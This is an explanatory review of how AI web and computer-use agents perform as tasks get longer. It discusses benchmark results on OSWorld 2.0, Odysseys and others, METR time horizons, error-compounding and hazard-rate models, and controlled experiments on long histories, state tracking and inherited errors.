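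Another possible exception comes from *GTA* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which drew the opposite conclusion. The researchers had a language model write questions that require facts from two web pages, on the same site or on different ones. One question asks for the largest single dose of diphenhydramine for insomnia, and whether it is safe to take with sodium oxybate. The researchers then gave such questions to an agent running on GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

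| Health websites | Sites | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mayo Clinic and WebMD | 2 | 12.5% |
| CDC and WebMD | 2 | 8.2% |
| Drugs.com and CVS Health | 2 | 4.2% |
| CDC | 1 | 8.2% |
| NIH | 1 | 6.0% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that success is considerably lower across sites, but their results for several health sites show no consistent drop. They report moderate success on CVS Health alone, but the agent did no better on the CDC's site alone than on the CDC and WebMD together, and it did worse on the NIH's site than on Mayo Clinic and WebMD. The single-site questions also require two pages, so this comparison isolates the effect of the extra website better than WebArena's does. Success may still be lower across some of the more than 50 sites they used.

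The evidence is weak either way, though, because an agent that succeeds on fewer than one task in ten has little room for its score to fall. The questions also contain errors, since reviewers accepted only 87 of 100 sampled answers as correct. In 90 of 100 failed runs, the agent had not reached all the pages it needed, whereas reaching the right page was usually the easy part of a *WebChoreArena* task. GPT-4o's scores may be too low to reveal a difference between one site and two that might appear with a newer model that found the pages more reliably.

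### Scores on tasks that take people hours

The most detailed results on task length come from OSWorld 2.0, which is only partly a test of web agents because it also covers desktop programs. Each task involves 2.44 applications or web services on average, and the web services run on 31 sites that the testers control. In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim by reading the company's rules, matching receipts in an email account to bank charges, and finding the employee's details in an old report. It may also have to change the claim when a new email arrives partway through.

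Tasks in the earlier version of OSWorld take a person a median of about two minutes, compared with 1.6 hours in OSWorld 2.0. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on an updated edition of the earlier version. It completed 20.6% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, the best result when the benchmark launched in June 2026. *OSWorld 2.0* also adds specialist software, instructions that change during the task and information that the agent has to work out for itself, so the 63-point fall reflects both longer tasks and harder work.

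Scores have risen quickly since launch. OSWorld 2.0 reports full completion and a partial score, similar to the perfect rate and rubric score in Odysseys. Each task has about 27 checks, so the two scores can differ widely. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* gathers both measures for recent models.

| Model | Full completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% |
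| NorthCUA-Pro | 30.6% | 66.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 36.1% | 72.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.7% | 81.8% |

The testers corrected some tasks and checks between these runs, so small differences in score mean little. Opus 5.5's result comes from a September 2026 revision, which Anthropic calls OSWorld 2.1. Fable 5.1 completed 42.8% of tasks on that revision, about one percentage point more than before, so the revision probably explains little of Opus 5.5's lead.

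The scores above 70% that circulated in autumn 2026 include credit for partly completed tasks. OpenAI reported 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol in the same comparison. Steel.dev, which tracks benchmark results, lists Sol's 65.7% as a partial score on a subset of tasks that run offline. According to the *NorthCUA Technical Report*, that subset has 82 of the 108 tasks. Astra's 72.6% is therefore almost certainly a partial score on the same subset. In full runs of the benchmark, Sol earned 62.7% of the credit but completed only 27.3% of the tasks.

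Public leaderboards add to the confusion by using different measures. Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2.0* page ranks models by partial score because partial scores separate them better, while Epoch AI charts full completions. Sol could therefore appear at 63% on one site and 27% on the other, with both figures correct. Full completion matters more to someone who wants an expense claim filed, since a claim with the wrong account code may be returned even if the rest is right.

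From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.5, full completion rose by 28 points and the partial score by 27. Agents now finish nearly half of these tasks, and they still earn considerable partial credit on the rest.

Training on long tasks appears to help. NorthCUA-Pro fully completed 9.3% of OSWorld 2.0 tasks after general training on using software. The team then trained it on about 3,000 successful long runs, averaging roughly 100 interactions each, and the rate rose to 27.3%. They had also selected those runs for quality, so length may not be the only reason for the gain.

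### Success by task duration

*OSWorld 2.0* also groups the tasks by how long they would take a person, based on estimates from two annotators. This breakdown covers four models available at launch but not Opus 4.8, and its figures count only fully completed tasks.

| Time for a person | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 24.0% | 20.0% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
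| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 19.0% | 19.0% | 14.3% | 9.5% |
| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 4.8% | 5.0% | 9.5% | 0% |
| 163 minutes or more | 17 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Success rates for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 fell only a few points between the shortest tasks and those of around two hours, then dropped to nearly zero on longer tasks. GPT-5.5 completed 14 of the 70 tasks under 137 minutes and one of the 38 longer ones. That difference is unlikely to be chance, but the groups are too small to show exactly where the drop begins. The zeros for the 17 longest tasks also don't rule out a low success rate, because a model that could complete one such task in ten would still fail all 17 about one time in six.

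Reviewers judged that running out of steps or time had seriously held GPT-5.5 back in only one of its 108 runs, so the 500-step limit does not explain its failures on long tasks. They judged that it had seriously held Opus 4.7 back in 26 runs, so a higher limit might have turned some of that model's failures on long tasks into successes.

Newer models may have changed this pattern, but Opus 5.5's overall score of 48.7% doesn't show whether it did. The score corresponds to about 53 completed tasks, which could include several of the 17 longest or none of them, since the other groups contain 91 tasks.

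Agents also struggled with many short tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* classifies a task as hard if five models earned less than 30% of the credit on average, and as easy if they earned more than 70%. Of the tasks that take a person more than two hours, 76.3% were hard. Of those that take less than half an hour, 44.4% were hard and only 11.1% were easy. On a travel-booking site with a moving pop-up, for example, an agent working from a screenshot may click where the close button used to be. The delay between seeing the page and acting on it can cause this error in a task of any length.

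## What probability theory predicts when errors accumulate

An agent can be very reliable at each step and still fail most long tasks. Suppose a task has n steps, all of which must succeed, and each succeeds with probability p regardless of earlier steps. The chance of finishing the task is then pⁿ, which falls as n grows if p is less than 1. Researchers call this error compounding.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | Steps at which success falls to about 50% |
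|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% | 693 |

An agent that makes a tenth as many errors can therefore handle tasks about ten times as long with the same success rate. The difference is small on short tasks but grows with length. An agent that gets 99% of steps right finishes 90% of ten-step tasks and 37% of 100-step tasks, while one that gets 99.9% right finishes 99% and 90%. An agent can nearly solve a benchmark of short tasks and still fail longer ones, even if no single step in the longer tasks is harder.

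The formula works for agent steps or planned steps, as long as p and n use the same unit. If each of the five planned steps in the Santa Barbara trip takes ten agent steps, and the agent gets 99% of those right, it completes 90% of planned steps and 61% of trips.

The formula describes the perfect rate, but the average rubric score also depends on whether an error in one step affects later steps. If a task has ten planned steps, each with one requirement and a 90% chance of success, the perfect rate is 35%. If the steps are unrelated, the average rubric score is still 90%, regardless of the number of steps. If the first error makes every later step fail, the average falls to 59%. Making tasks longer by adding unrelated steps should therefore lower the perfect rate but not the average rubric score. On Odysseys, both fell as tasks got longer.

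### When the agent repairs some of its errors

Agents also notice and fix some mistakes, for example by going back from a wrong page. If an agent repairs a share r of its errors, its effective success rate per step is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − r). With p at 99% and r at 80%, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.2%, and success on a 100-step task rises from 37% to about 82%. With half the errors repaired, success would rise from 37% to 61%.

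An agent can only repair errors it notices. A dead link is obvious, but a hotel search for the wrong night returns normal results. If a fifth of errors leave no visible sign, r can't rise above 80% unless the agent rechecks work that looks fine. The formula also ignores the steps that repairs use, which count toward the agent's step limit.

*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on the role of human judgment in autonomous AI, points out that asking a model to reconsider can also turn correct answers into wrong ones, and recommends counting both repairs and spoiled answers. If the agent spoils a share s of its correct steps, the effective rate becomes p(1 − s) + (1 − p)r. In the example above, spoiling one correct step in 500 lowers the 100-step figure from 82% to 67%. If the agent spoils more than about one in 125, it would do better without rechecking, because correct steps are so much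 more common than errors.

### METR's time horizon and Ord's half-life

Some researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measure task length by the time a person needs rather than by the number of steps. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people need for tasks that the model completes with 50% success. The team timed skilled people on software and research tasks, ran the models on the same tasks, and fitted a curve of success against human time. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes.

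The horizon does not measure how long an agent works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete. METR also doesn't count separate jobs as one long task, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By that standard, much of the trip to 30 baseball stadiums in Odysseys consists of many short tasks.

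*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) shows that a version of pⁿ fits the METR results fairly well, with minutes of human time in place of steps. The agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work, known as a constant hazard rate. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of finishing a task of length t is 0.5^(t/h), so the horizon is a half-life, as in radioactive decay.

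Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. An agent should reach 80% success only on tasks about a third as long as those it completes half the time, 90% on tasks about a seventh as long, and 99% on tasks about a seventieth as long. If it completes half of the tasks that take a person an hour, it would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person less than a minute.

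Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the whole task, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes. But the evidence for the exact shape of the curve was thin. A constant failure rate predicts an 80% horizon 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the reported ratios fall on both sides of that. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. In March 2026, METR corrected a fitting mistake and gave figures of about 20 and 55 minutes (as cited in *The Ineliminable Anchor*), a ratio of 0.36. An earlier version of the METR paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), put the ratio across models at roughly a fifth.

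### Objections to a constant rate

In February 2026, Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* withdrew the assumption that the failure rate is constant. New fits to METR's data had used the Weibull distribution, which allows the failure rate to change during a task. Success is then 0.5 raised to the power (t/h)ᵏ. The failure rate is constant if k is 1, falls over time if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Every model had a k below 1, typically around 0.6, and people had a k of about 0.37. The next table shows what those values imply for agents and people with the same 50% horizon.

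| Task length compared with the 50% horizon | Constant rate (k = 1) | Agents (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 times | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 10 times | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

With a lower k, success is higher on very long tasks and lower on short ones. The choice of curve matters most when estimating horizons at high reliability. Ord notes that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon a twentieth as long as METR's curve does, and that both curves fit the data about equally well.

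A falling error rate can appear even if every task has a constant error rate, as long as some tasks are harder than others. It therefore doesn't necessarily mean that agents become safer as they go on, which would seem to contradict error compounding. For example, an agent might make an error on 0.1% of the steps in easy tasks and 5% in hard ones, with half the tasks of every length being easy.

| Steps | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks | A single rate that matches at 10 steps |
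|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 60% | 79% | 79% |
| 50 | 95% | 8% | 51% | 32% |
| 100 | 90% | 0.6% | 46% | 10% |
| 200 | 82% | Nearly 0% | 41% | 1% |

Overall success falls quickly at first and then levels off, even though the chance of an error at each step does not fall during any task. By 100 steps, the agent has failed almost all the hard tasks, so nearly all its successes are on easy ones, where it rarely makes an error. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

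Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that a curve of success against task length can never rule out a failure rate that rises within each task. Repeated runs of the same task provide more information because, at a constant error rate, an agent is exactly as likely to succeed twice on one task as to succeed once on a task twice as long. In the example above, the agent would succeed in both runs on 67% of the ten-step tasks, the same as its success rate on 20-step tasks. If the error rate fell during a task, the task with the matching single-run success rate would be more than twice as long, and if the error rate rose, it would be less than twice as long.

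Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no evidence of a falling rate for any model. For the five strongest models in the older of two data releases, the results pointed to a rising rate, as would happen if early errors made later ones more likely. In the newer release, this finding disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on. Even where it holds, the rate could also rise because a task twice as long for a person may be more than twice as hard for an agent. The test also assumes that repeated runs are independent and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length.

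Repeated runs give more direct evidence that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. METR examined GPT-5's results on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a range that includes the model's horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. GPT-5 always completed about a third of these tasks, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on every task, six runs of the same task would all have ended the same way only about 3% of the time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found the same pattern across 26 AI systems. All of a system's runs on a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if each run's chance of success had depended only on the system and the task's length.

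Nguyen and Fithian also found that tasks that take a person 2 minutes were about as hard for AI systems as tasks that take 30. If the failure rate per minute of human time were constant, an agent that completed 80% of the 2-minute tasks would complete only about 4% of the 30-minute ones. Human time predicts difficulty well across METR's full range of tasks, but poorly between 2 and 30 minutes.

Longer tasks should have lower success rates only if the added length creates more chances to fail. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes and 67.4% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes, a small drop for a large difference in length. METR suspects that questions about long videos don't require a greater number of basic steps than questions about short ones.

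### Time horizons on browser and computer tasks

The same METR study estimated that, as of March 2025, horizons on WebArena and the original OSWorld were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software and reasoning tasks. A model with a 100-minute horizon on software would therefore have a horizon of 1 to 2.5 minutes on those two benchmarks. If the failure rate is constant within each task type, it would also be 40 to 100 times as high per minute of human work.

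Inaccurate clicking may explain part of the gap. OSWorld attributes 75% of the failures examined to it, but METR doubts that it explains the low scores on WebArena, where agents can read the page as text. Browsing may also involve more actions per minute than programming, where a person spends much of the time thinking. If so, the error rate per action could be similar in both.

These estimates are rough because METR had to assume how steeply success falls as tasks get longer for benchmarks that published only overall scores. They are also old. At the time, horizons on computer tasks were roughly two years behind those on software and growing about as fast. Claude Opus 5.5 now completes nearly half of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, which take humans a median of about 1.6 hours, so its horizon on that kind of work is probably near that length.

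Software horizons have grown too. METR updated its measurements in November 2026, and Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that is 40 hours, the computer-use horizon is still about 25 times shorter. The comparison involves two different models, and the horizons are uncertain. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that capabilities are getting harder to measure. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that a plausible systematic error in the human completion times would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but hardly change how fast they grow.

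### Testing the formula on Odysseys

The Odysseys results provide a test of whether failures are independent. Jang and colleagues report that Opus 4.6 met 68.9% of the requirements on average, and that tasks averaged 6.1 requirements. If it met each requirement independently at that rate, it would have a perfect score on about 10% of tasks (0.689 to the power 6.1), but it had one on 44.5%.

The number of requirements varies from 3 to 12, and tasks with few requirements are easier to complete perfectly. But even the most favourable mix of short and long tasks with the same average number of requirements would raise the prediction only to 22%. The failures must therefore cluster, with several in some tasks and none in others. On the tasks it did not complete perfectly, Opus 4.6 met only about 44% of the requirements.

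Some of this clustering arises because the benchmark combines easy and hard tasks, but it also appears among the hard tasks alone. Opus 4.6 met 53.2% of the requirements in the 109 hard tasks. If failures were independent and each task had about 6.6 requirements, the average for the 80 hard tasks added later, it would meet every requirement in 1.6% of the tasks, or about two, but it did so in 12. GPT-5.4 met 33.8% of the requirements and completed four tasks, while the same calculation predicts none.

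A single mistake, such as choosing the wrong airport in the Santa Barbara trip, can make an agent miss several requirements at once. An agent that reaches the step limit while still collecting information also fails every requirement about the final document. Hard tasks differ in difficulty, as METR's tasks of similar length do. The scores alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

Checking whether the error rate is constant requires the number of planned steps in each task, but Jang and colleagues give only a range for each difficulty level. The next table therefore uses illustrative counts of 5 steps for easy tasks, 7 for medium and 10 for hard. Each percentage is the success rate per planned step that would produce the model's perfect rate at that level.

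| Model | Easy (5 steps assumed) | Medium (7 assumed) | Hard (10 assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.6% | 95% | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96% | 93% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% | 91% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 79% | 78% | 73% |

A constant error rate per step does not fit the three stronger models. Opus 4.6's error rate per planned step rises from 0.4% on easy tasks to 5% on medium tasks and 20% on hard ones. The easy figure comes from a single failure in 45 tasks, so the true rate could be as high as 2.5%, but the hard figure is too far above that for chance to explain the difference. Qwen3.5-9B comes close to a constant rate, but this may be a coincidence, since the result depends on the assumed step counts and on only five completed hard tasks.

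The assumed step counts could be wrong, but not by enough to explain why Opus 4.6 completes only 11% of hard tasks. At its per-step success rate on medium tasks, hard tasks would need about 46 planned steps each to bring completion that low. More likely, each planned step in a hard task involves more work, as in the stadium trip.

The step budget, which the formula leaves out, matters even more. An agent that needs 130 agent steps will fail a test that stops at 100, however reliable it is. When Jang and colleagues allowed 200 agent steps, Opus 4.6 completed 64.5% of 76 hard tasks, up from about 10% at 100. With ten planned steps per task, that implies a success rate of 96% per planned step, about the same as on medium tasks under the original limit. Most of the apparent fall in reliability between medium and hard tasks may therefore come from runs that the limit cut off. The agent might also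 have completed more medium tasks with a larger budget, so some difference between the levels could remain.

The step budget is less likely to explain the gap between easy and medium tasks, since these need fewer steps. Each step in a medium task may be harder than in an easy one. When a task involves more websites, more sites can also block the agent, and the formula omits this unless each site is counted as an extra step that can fail.

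The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much of the cross-site gap on WebArena comes from extra steps. NorthCUA-Mini completed 70.7% of single-site tasks and 25% of cross-site tasks. If it made errors at the same rate per agent step on both, the greater median length of cross-site tasks would lower its success rate to about 39%, or to 52% if only successful runs are used to compare lengths. On these figures, extra steps account for between two-fifths and seven-tenths of the drop. The true share is probably lower, because success on a mixture of easy and hard tasks falls more slowly with length than the formula predicts.

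## Controlled experiments that place the same work in a longer run

The benchmark comparisons above use different groups of tasks, so any difference between the groups could explain a lower score. A controlled experiment keeps a piece of work the same and changes what surrounds it. If an agent can book a hotel near LAX when that is the whole request, but fails when it is the third errand of a trip, the booking itself can't be too hard for it.

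Within the trip, the agent could fail for at least three reasons. It may inherit a mistake, for example by noting the wrong arrival date during the flight search and then searching correctly for the wrong night. Its context may be overloaded, so that it overlooks the right date in its history among dozens of pages from other sites. Or it may lose a subgoal and go straight from the flight to the rental car. These problems need different remedies, but many experiments change the conditions for several of them at once.

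### The same subtask alone and inside a project

*HandsOffBench* (Chua, 2026) makes the most direct comparison. Its 32 everyday projects were collected from people with varied backgrounds and rebuilt in a simulated world of 70 web applications, 194 services that store what the agent does, and environments for running code. Later subtasks depend on decisions, calculated values and files from earlier ones, and a run can take thousands of steps. Coded checks and rubrics cover an average of 195 criteria per project.

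The best model fully completed 31.5% of subtasks with a minimal harness and 38.5% with a more capable one. No model completed any of the 32 projects in full with any harness, which is not very surprising given these subtask rates. If an agent had a 38.5% chance of completing each subtask, independent of the others, it would finish fewer than 1% of projects with five subtasks and most likely none of the 32.

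Chua also gave agents a subset of the subtasks on their own, with identical scoring criteria. The agents, which used frontier models of late 2026, did substantially worse on these subtasks inside the complete projects. Since the work and the grading were the same, this is good evidence that a longer run lowers success, but it doesn't show why. Inside a project, an agent begins a subtask with its own earlier results, a long history and other subtasks still to do, so all three problems could contribute.

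### Short web tasks joined together

Furuta, Matsuo and colleagues made a similar comparison with much simpler tasks in an older paper, *Exposing Limitations of Language Model Agents in Sequential-Task Compositions on the Web* (2023). They started from MiniWoB, a benchmark of very short tasks on simulated pages, such as ticking checkboxes, entering a password or closing a dialog box. They joined two to eight of these with phrases such as "and then" to make CompWoB, a set of 50 longer tasks.

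The experiments tested prompted agents, which used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 with written instructions and a few worked examples, and fine-tuned agents, which used much smaller models trained on demonstrations of the single tasks. The researchers also trained an improved fine-tuned model, HTML-T5++. None of the agents had training or examples for the combined tasks. The last two columns of the table show the pⁿ model's predictions, based on each agent's success on single tasks.

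| Agents | Single tasks | Joined tasks | Predicted for two tasks | Predicted for eight tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 94.0% | 24.9% | 88% | 61% |
| Fine-tuned | 85.4% | 54.8% | 73% | 28% |
| HTML-T5++ | 95.2% | 61.5% | 91% | 67% |

The earlier fine-tuned agents did about as well as the formula predicts for chains of four tasks, but the prompted agents did far worse than it predicts even for chains of eight. The predictions are rough because they use the average success rate over all single tasks, while Furuta and colleagues chose which tasks to join partly by difficulty. Still, the chosen tasks would have to be much harder than average to account for the whole drop. With chains of four, the prompted agents would have to succeed on each task about 71% of the time instead of 94%.

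The joined tasks took only 7.2 steps on average, compared with 3.6 for the single ones, so a long history can't explain the lower success either. The instructions grew more, from about 9 tokens to 37, and both instruction length and page complexity helped predict success.

In a second test, the team kept the pages and the joined tasks the same and changed only the order in which the instructions mentioned the tasks. The original instructions listed A, then B, then C, while the new ones listed B and C first, to be done "after solving task A". Success dropped by 23.8% for the fine-tuned agents and by 6.9% for the prompted ones, which had a lower success rate to begin with. Some of the difficulty therefore lay in working out from the request what to do and when.

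GPT-4 is more than three years old, and newer agents seem to have largely overcome this problem on short chains. Opus 4.6 completed nearly all the easy tasks in Odysseys, many of which are a series of errands. CompWoB remains useful because it shows that joining tasks can lower success by more than the error rates on the separate tasks would predict.

### A web agent with a long history

Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents*, studied how web agents perform when they need information from much earlier in their history. They split each of 56 tasks on live websites, all of which a Claude-based agent had completed before, into two parts. The second part left out a detail that the agent could get only from the first. For example, the first part might be to find hotels near an airport, and the second to find restaurants near "that airport".

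After the agent finished the first part, the researchers added records of unrelated tasks to its history, bringing it to between 25,000 and 150,000 tokens. The records listed the thoughts, actions, reflections and page addresses from each step. The agent then received the second part. In a comparison condition, it received the second part immediately after the first. To succeed, the agent had to pass every checkpoint in the task, such as opening the right product page. The researchers used fixed rules to check this.

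With no unrelated history, the models completed 40% to 50% of the tasks. At 150,000 tokens, o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, fell from 46.2% to 21.2%. GPT-4.1, which does not reason before it answers, fell from 44.4% to 2.7%. Claude 3.7 and Llama 4 also did much worse with added history. Chung and colleagues report that success fell sharply once they added any unrelated history, not only at the greatest lengths.

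When the researchers added the unrelated records to the history, they also moved the browser to the last page of the last unrelated task, so the agent had to recognise that it was on the wrong website and go back. A drop that begins with the first added records could therefore come from this move as well as from the extra text.

The researchers recorded whether each agent returned to the right site. The first three columns of figures below combine the results for different history lengths, and the last column is calculated from the first three.

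| Model | Completed the task | Returned to the right site but failed | Did not return | Success among runs that returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 25.1% | 26.9% | 48.0% | 48% |
| o4-mini | 21.7% | 37.4% | 40.9% | 37% |
| Llama 4 (up to 75,000 tokens) | 17.1% | 42.9% | 40.0% | 29% |
| GPT-4.1 | 7.0% | 21.0% | 72.0% | 25% |

Claude 3.7 completed about half of the tasks where it returned, roughly the same rate as the models achieved with no unrelated history, so failing to return may explain nearly all of its loss. GPT-4.1 completed only a quarter of the tasks where it returned, compared with 44.4% originally, so the added history seems to have hurt its later steps too. These comparisons are inexact because agents may have returned more often on easier tasks.

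Many agents that failed to return to the original task carried on with the unrelated work. In one case, the task was to find the park map for a Six Flags theme park in Mexico, but the latest unrelated record was about restaurants on Yelp, and agents tended to keep looking for restaurants. In the most extreme case, the agent forgot the original task and reported that it had finished the unrelated one.

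Agents also often failed by getting stuck in loops, which happened in about 44% of runs for GPT-4.1, 43% for o4-mini, 21% for Llama 4 and 17% for Claude 3.7. Most of these agents retried the same useless action until they ran out of steps, even though they were instructed not to repeat the previous action and were given a way to escape loops. Claude 3.7 and Llama 4 more often ran out of steps while still trying new things, sometimes on the wrong website. The mix of failures was not clearly related to the length of the history. These percentages are only a rough guide, because o4-mini's success rate is 33.9% in this breakdown but 21.7% in the table.

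The team also tried splitting the instructions. At every step, the model had to read the page, search the history, reflect on its last action, choose the next one and reply in a fixed format. In the new version, a separate call to the model first summarised the parts of the history that mattered for the current task, and the harness then added the summary to the context.

Adding a summary gave modest gains for Claude 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini at 150,000 tokens. The agents still had the full history, so they must have had some trouble finding the relevant part of it. But in a few cases the agent had a correct summary and still went on with the unrelated task instead of using it.

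All four models date from early 2025, so the size of the drop probably doesn't apply to current agents. Opus 4.6 completed most of its hard Odysseys tasks between its 100th and 200th steps, so a long run no longer prevents an agent from making progress. But Odysseys didn't test the same work with and without a long history, so Opus 4.6 could still have been less reliable late in a run than at the start.

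### Keeping track of what is done and what is left

The agent that went looking for restaurants had failed at state tracking, which means keeping an accurate record of what it has found, what it has done and what is left to do. State tracking is different from having enough room in the context. An agent can have every page in its history and still be wrong about whether it has paid. It can also keep a short, accurate list of finished subgoals but lose the price it found on the second site.

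*OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark of 300 long tasks on desktop, mobile and web systems, describes two cases that suggest a state-tracking problem. In a banking application, an agent submitted the same transfer twice. In a travel application, an agent that had to make five different bookings made one twice and left another out. All five bookings were confirmed, so a check of the total would have missed the mistake. GPT-5's weak results on the WebChoreArena tasks that carry information between pages suggest the same problem. None of these cases shows how much better the agent would have done with an accurate record.

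*Take It From Here* (Chen, 2026) tested whether coding agents that take over an existing software project do better when given a correct statement of what the software should now do. The agents had to work out from a long history of conversations which requirements still applied, update them with a new request and change the code. Across six combinations of model and harness and 37 projects, they succeeded completely in 11 of 222 attempts (4.95%). When they received the correct statement, they succeeded completely in 18 of 222 (8.11%).

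Agents lost track of requirements, and none of the six combinations worked out a fully correct set. In one case, an agent recovered the earlier constraints but dropped some when it added the new request. Giving the agents the correct requirements helped only slightly, because they also had trouble writing the code. With those requirements, 96.4% of the projects built and 91.0% passed the tests for existing features, but only 9.0% passed the tests for the requested changes.

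The same experiment might give a very different result on the web. An agent that knows the correct airport, date and remaining tasks can usually manage a hotel search, so more of its failures when planning a long trip could come from errors in its own record of these details. Testers could check this by giving one agent a correct list of findings and unfinished subgoals before each planned step, and comparing its success with that of an agent that keeps its own list.

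### Earlier errors in the history

Even an agent that knows what to do next may become less accurate as it goes on. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a task that requires no planning or web browsing. They gave a model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added that number to a running total. Every turn was about as hard as the last, and the model always had the information it needed.

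Nearly all the models in the researchers' first test got the first turn right almost every time. But by the 15th turn, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as runs went on. Carrying a wrong total forward can't explain this drop, because the researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to whatever total it already had.

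They then separated the effect of the history's length from the effect of the errors in it. They replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, chose what share would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If every earlier answer was right, any loss of accuracy since the first turn had to come from the length of the history. Any further loss when they planted more errors in a history of the same length had to come from the errors.

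With an error-free history, smaller models became less accurate by turn 100, while very large ones, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, stayed nearly perfect. But the very large models became less accurate as more errors were planted in the history. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest that it arises because language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a record full of mistakes is another mistake. If that is right, a wrong price from the first website could make an agent more likely to make mistakes on the third, even if the third has nothing to do with prices.

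Reasoning models seem to avoid the problem. When the researchers let Qwen3 models think before each answer, accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers suggest that training these models to reach correct answers may weaken their tendency to continue a pattern. They also suggest that the harness may have made each turn more independent by removing the models' earlier thoughts from the history.

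Models without this training got less help from other methods. Writing out their reasoning did not stop self-conditioning, and instructions to check their answers did not fully eliminate it. Removing the earlier history reduced it.

The direct test of reasoning models covers only one model family, from 2025, and uses an addition task that has little in common with browsing a website. The paper also reports self-conditioning in more realistic tests of agents, including WebShop, a simulated online shop. Most leading web agents now run on reasoning models, so self-conditioning probably affects them less than the results for older models suggest.

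Self-conditioning may not have disappeared, however. In the long-history experiment by Chung and colleagues, o4-mini also reasoned before it acted, and it got stuck in loops about as often as GPT-4.1. Their harness kept the agent's earlier thoughts in the history, whereas the Qwen3 models started each turn without theirs. This is only a hint that keeping earlier thoughts could matter, because a loop could have other causes, such as a button that doesn't respond. Self-conditioning would also produce a rising failure rate, and Zhao found tentative evidence of one in METR's data.

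### Mistakes left in the work

An error can also do damage after it has left the agent's history, because its effects remain, as when a wrong booking still exists. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, isolated this effect in coding. They used the histories of 140 open-source projects to build 280 chains of 20 requests each, in which every request starts from the code the agent left after the previous one. Each request opens a new conversation, so only the code carries over, and the agent has no long history to search and no record of its own errors. Hidden tests check the code after each request, but the agent never sees the results.

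The ten agents tested, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, completed 95% of requests given individually but only 51% of chains. The first figure counts requests and the second counts whole chains. At 95% per request, the pⁿ model predicts that an agent would complete 20 requests without a failure only 36% of the time. The 51% includes chains in which the agent repaired earlier failures by the end, and only 39% of chains had no missed request or newly broken test along the way. It is fairer to compare requests in both cases, and within chains the agents completed between 66% and 84% of them, about 74% on average.

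When all their earlier work had passed the hidden tests, agents did nearly as well on their own code as on the project developers' code, with a gap of less than 4 percentage points for every model. But after a mistake that nobody had pointed out, the next request failed about twice as often. GPT-6 Astra completed 93.9% of requests when no earlier request was still failing, 89.4% when one was, and 69.1% when at least three were.

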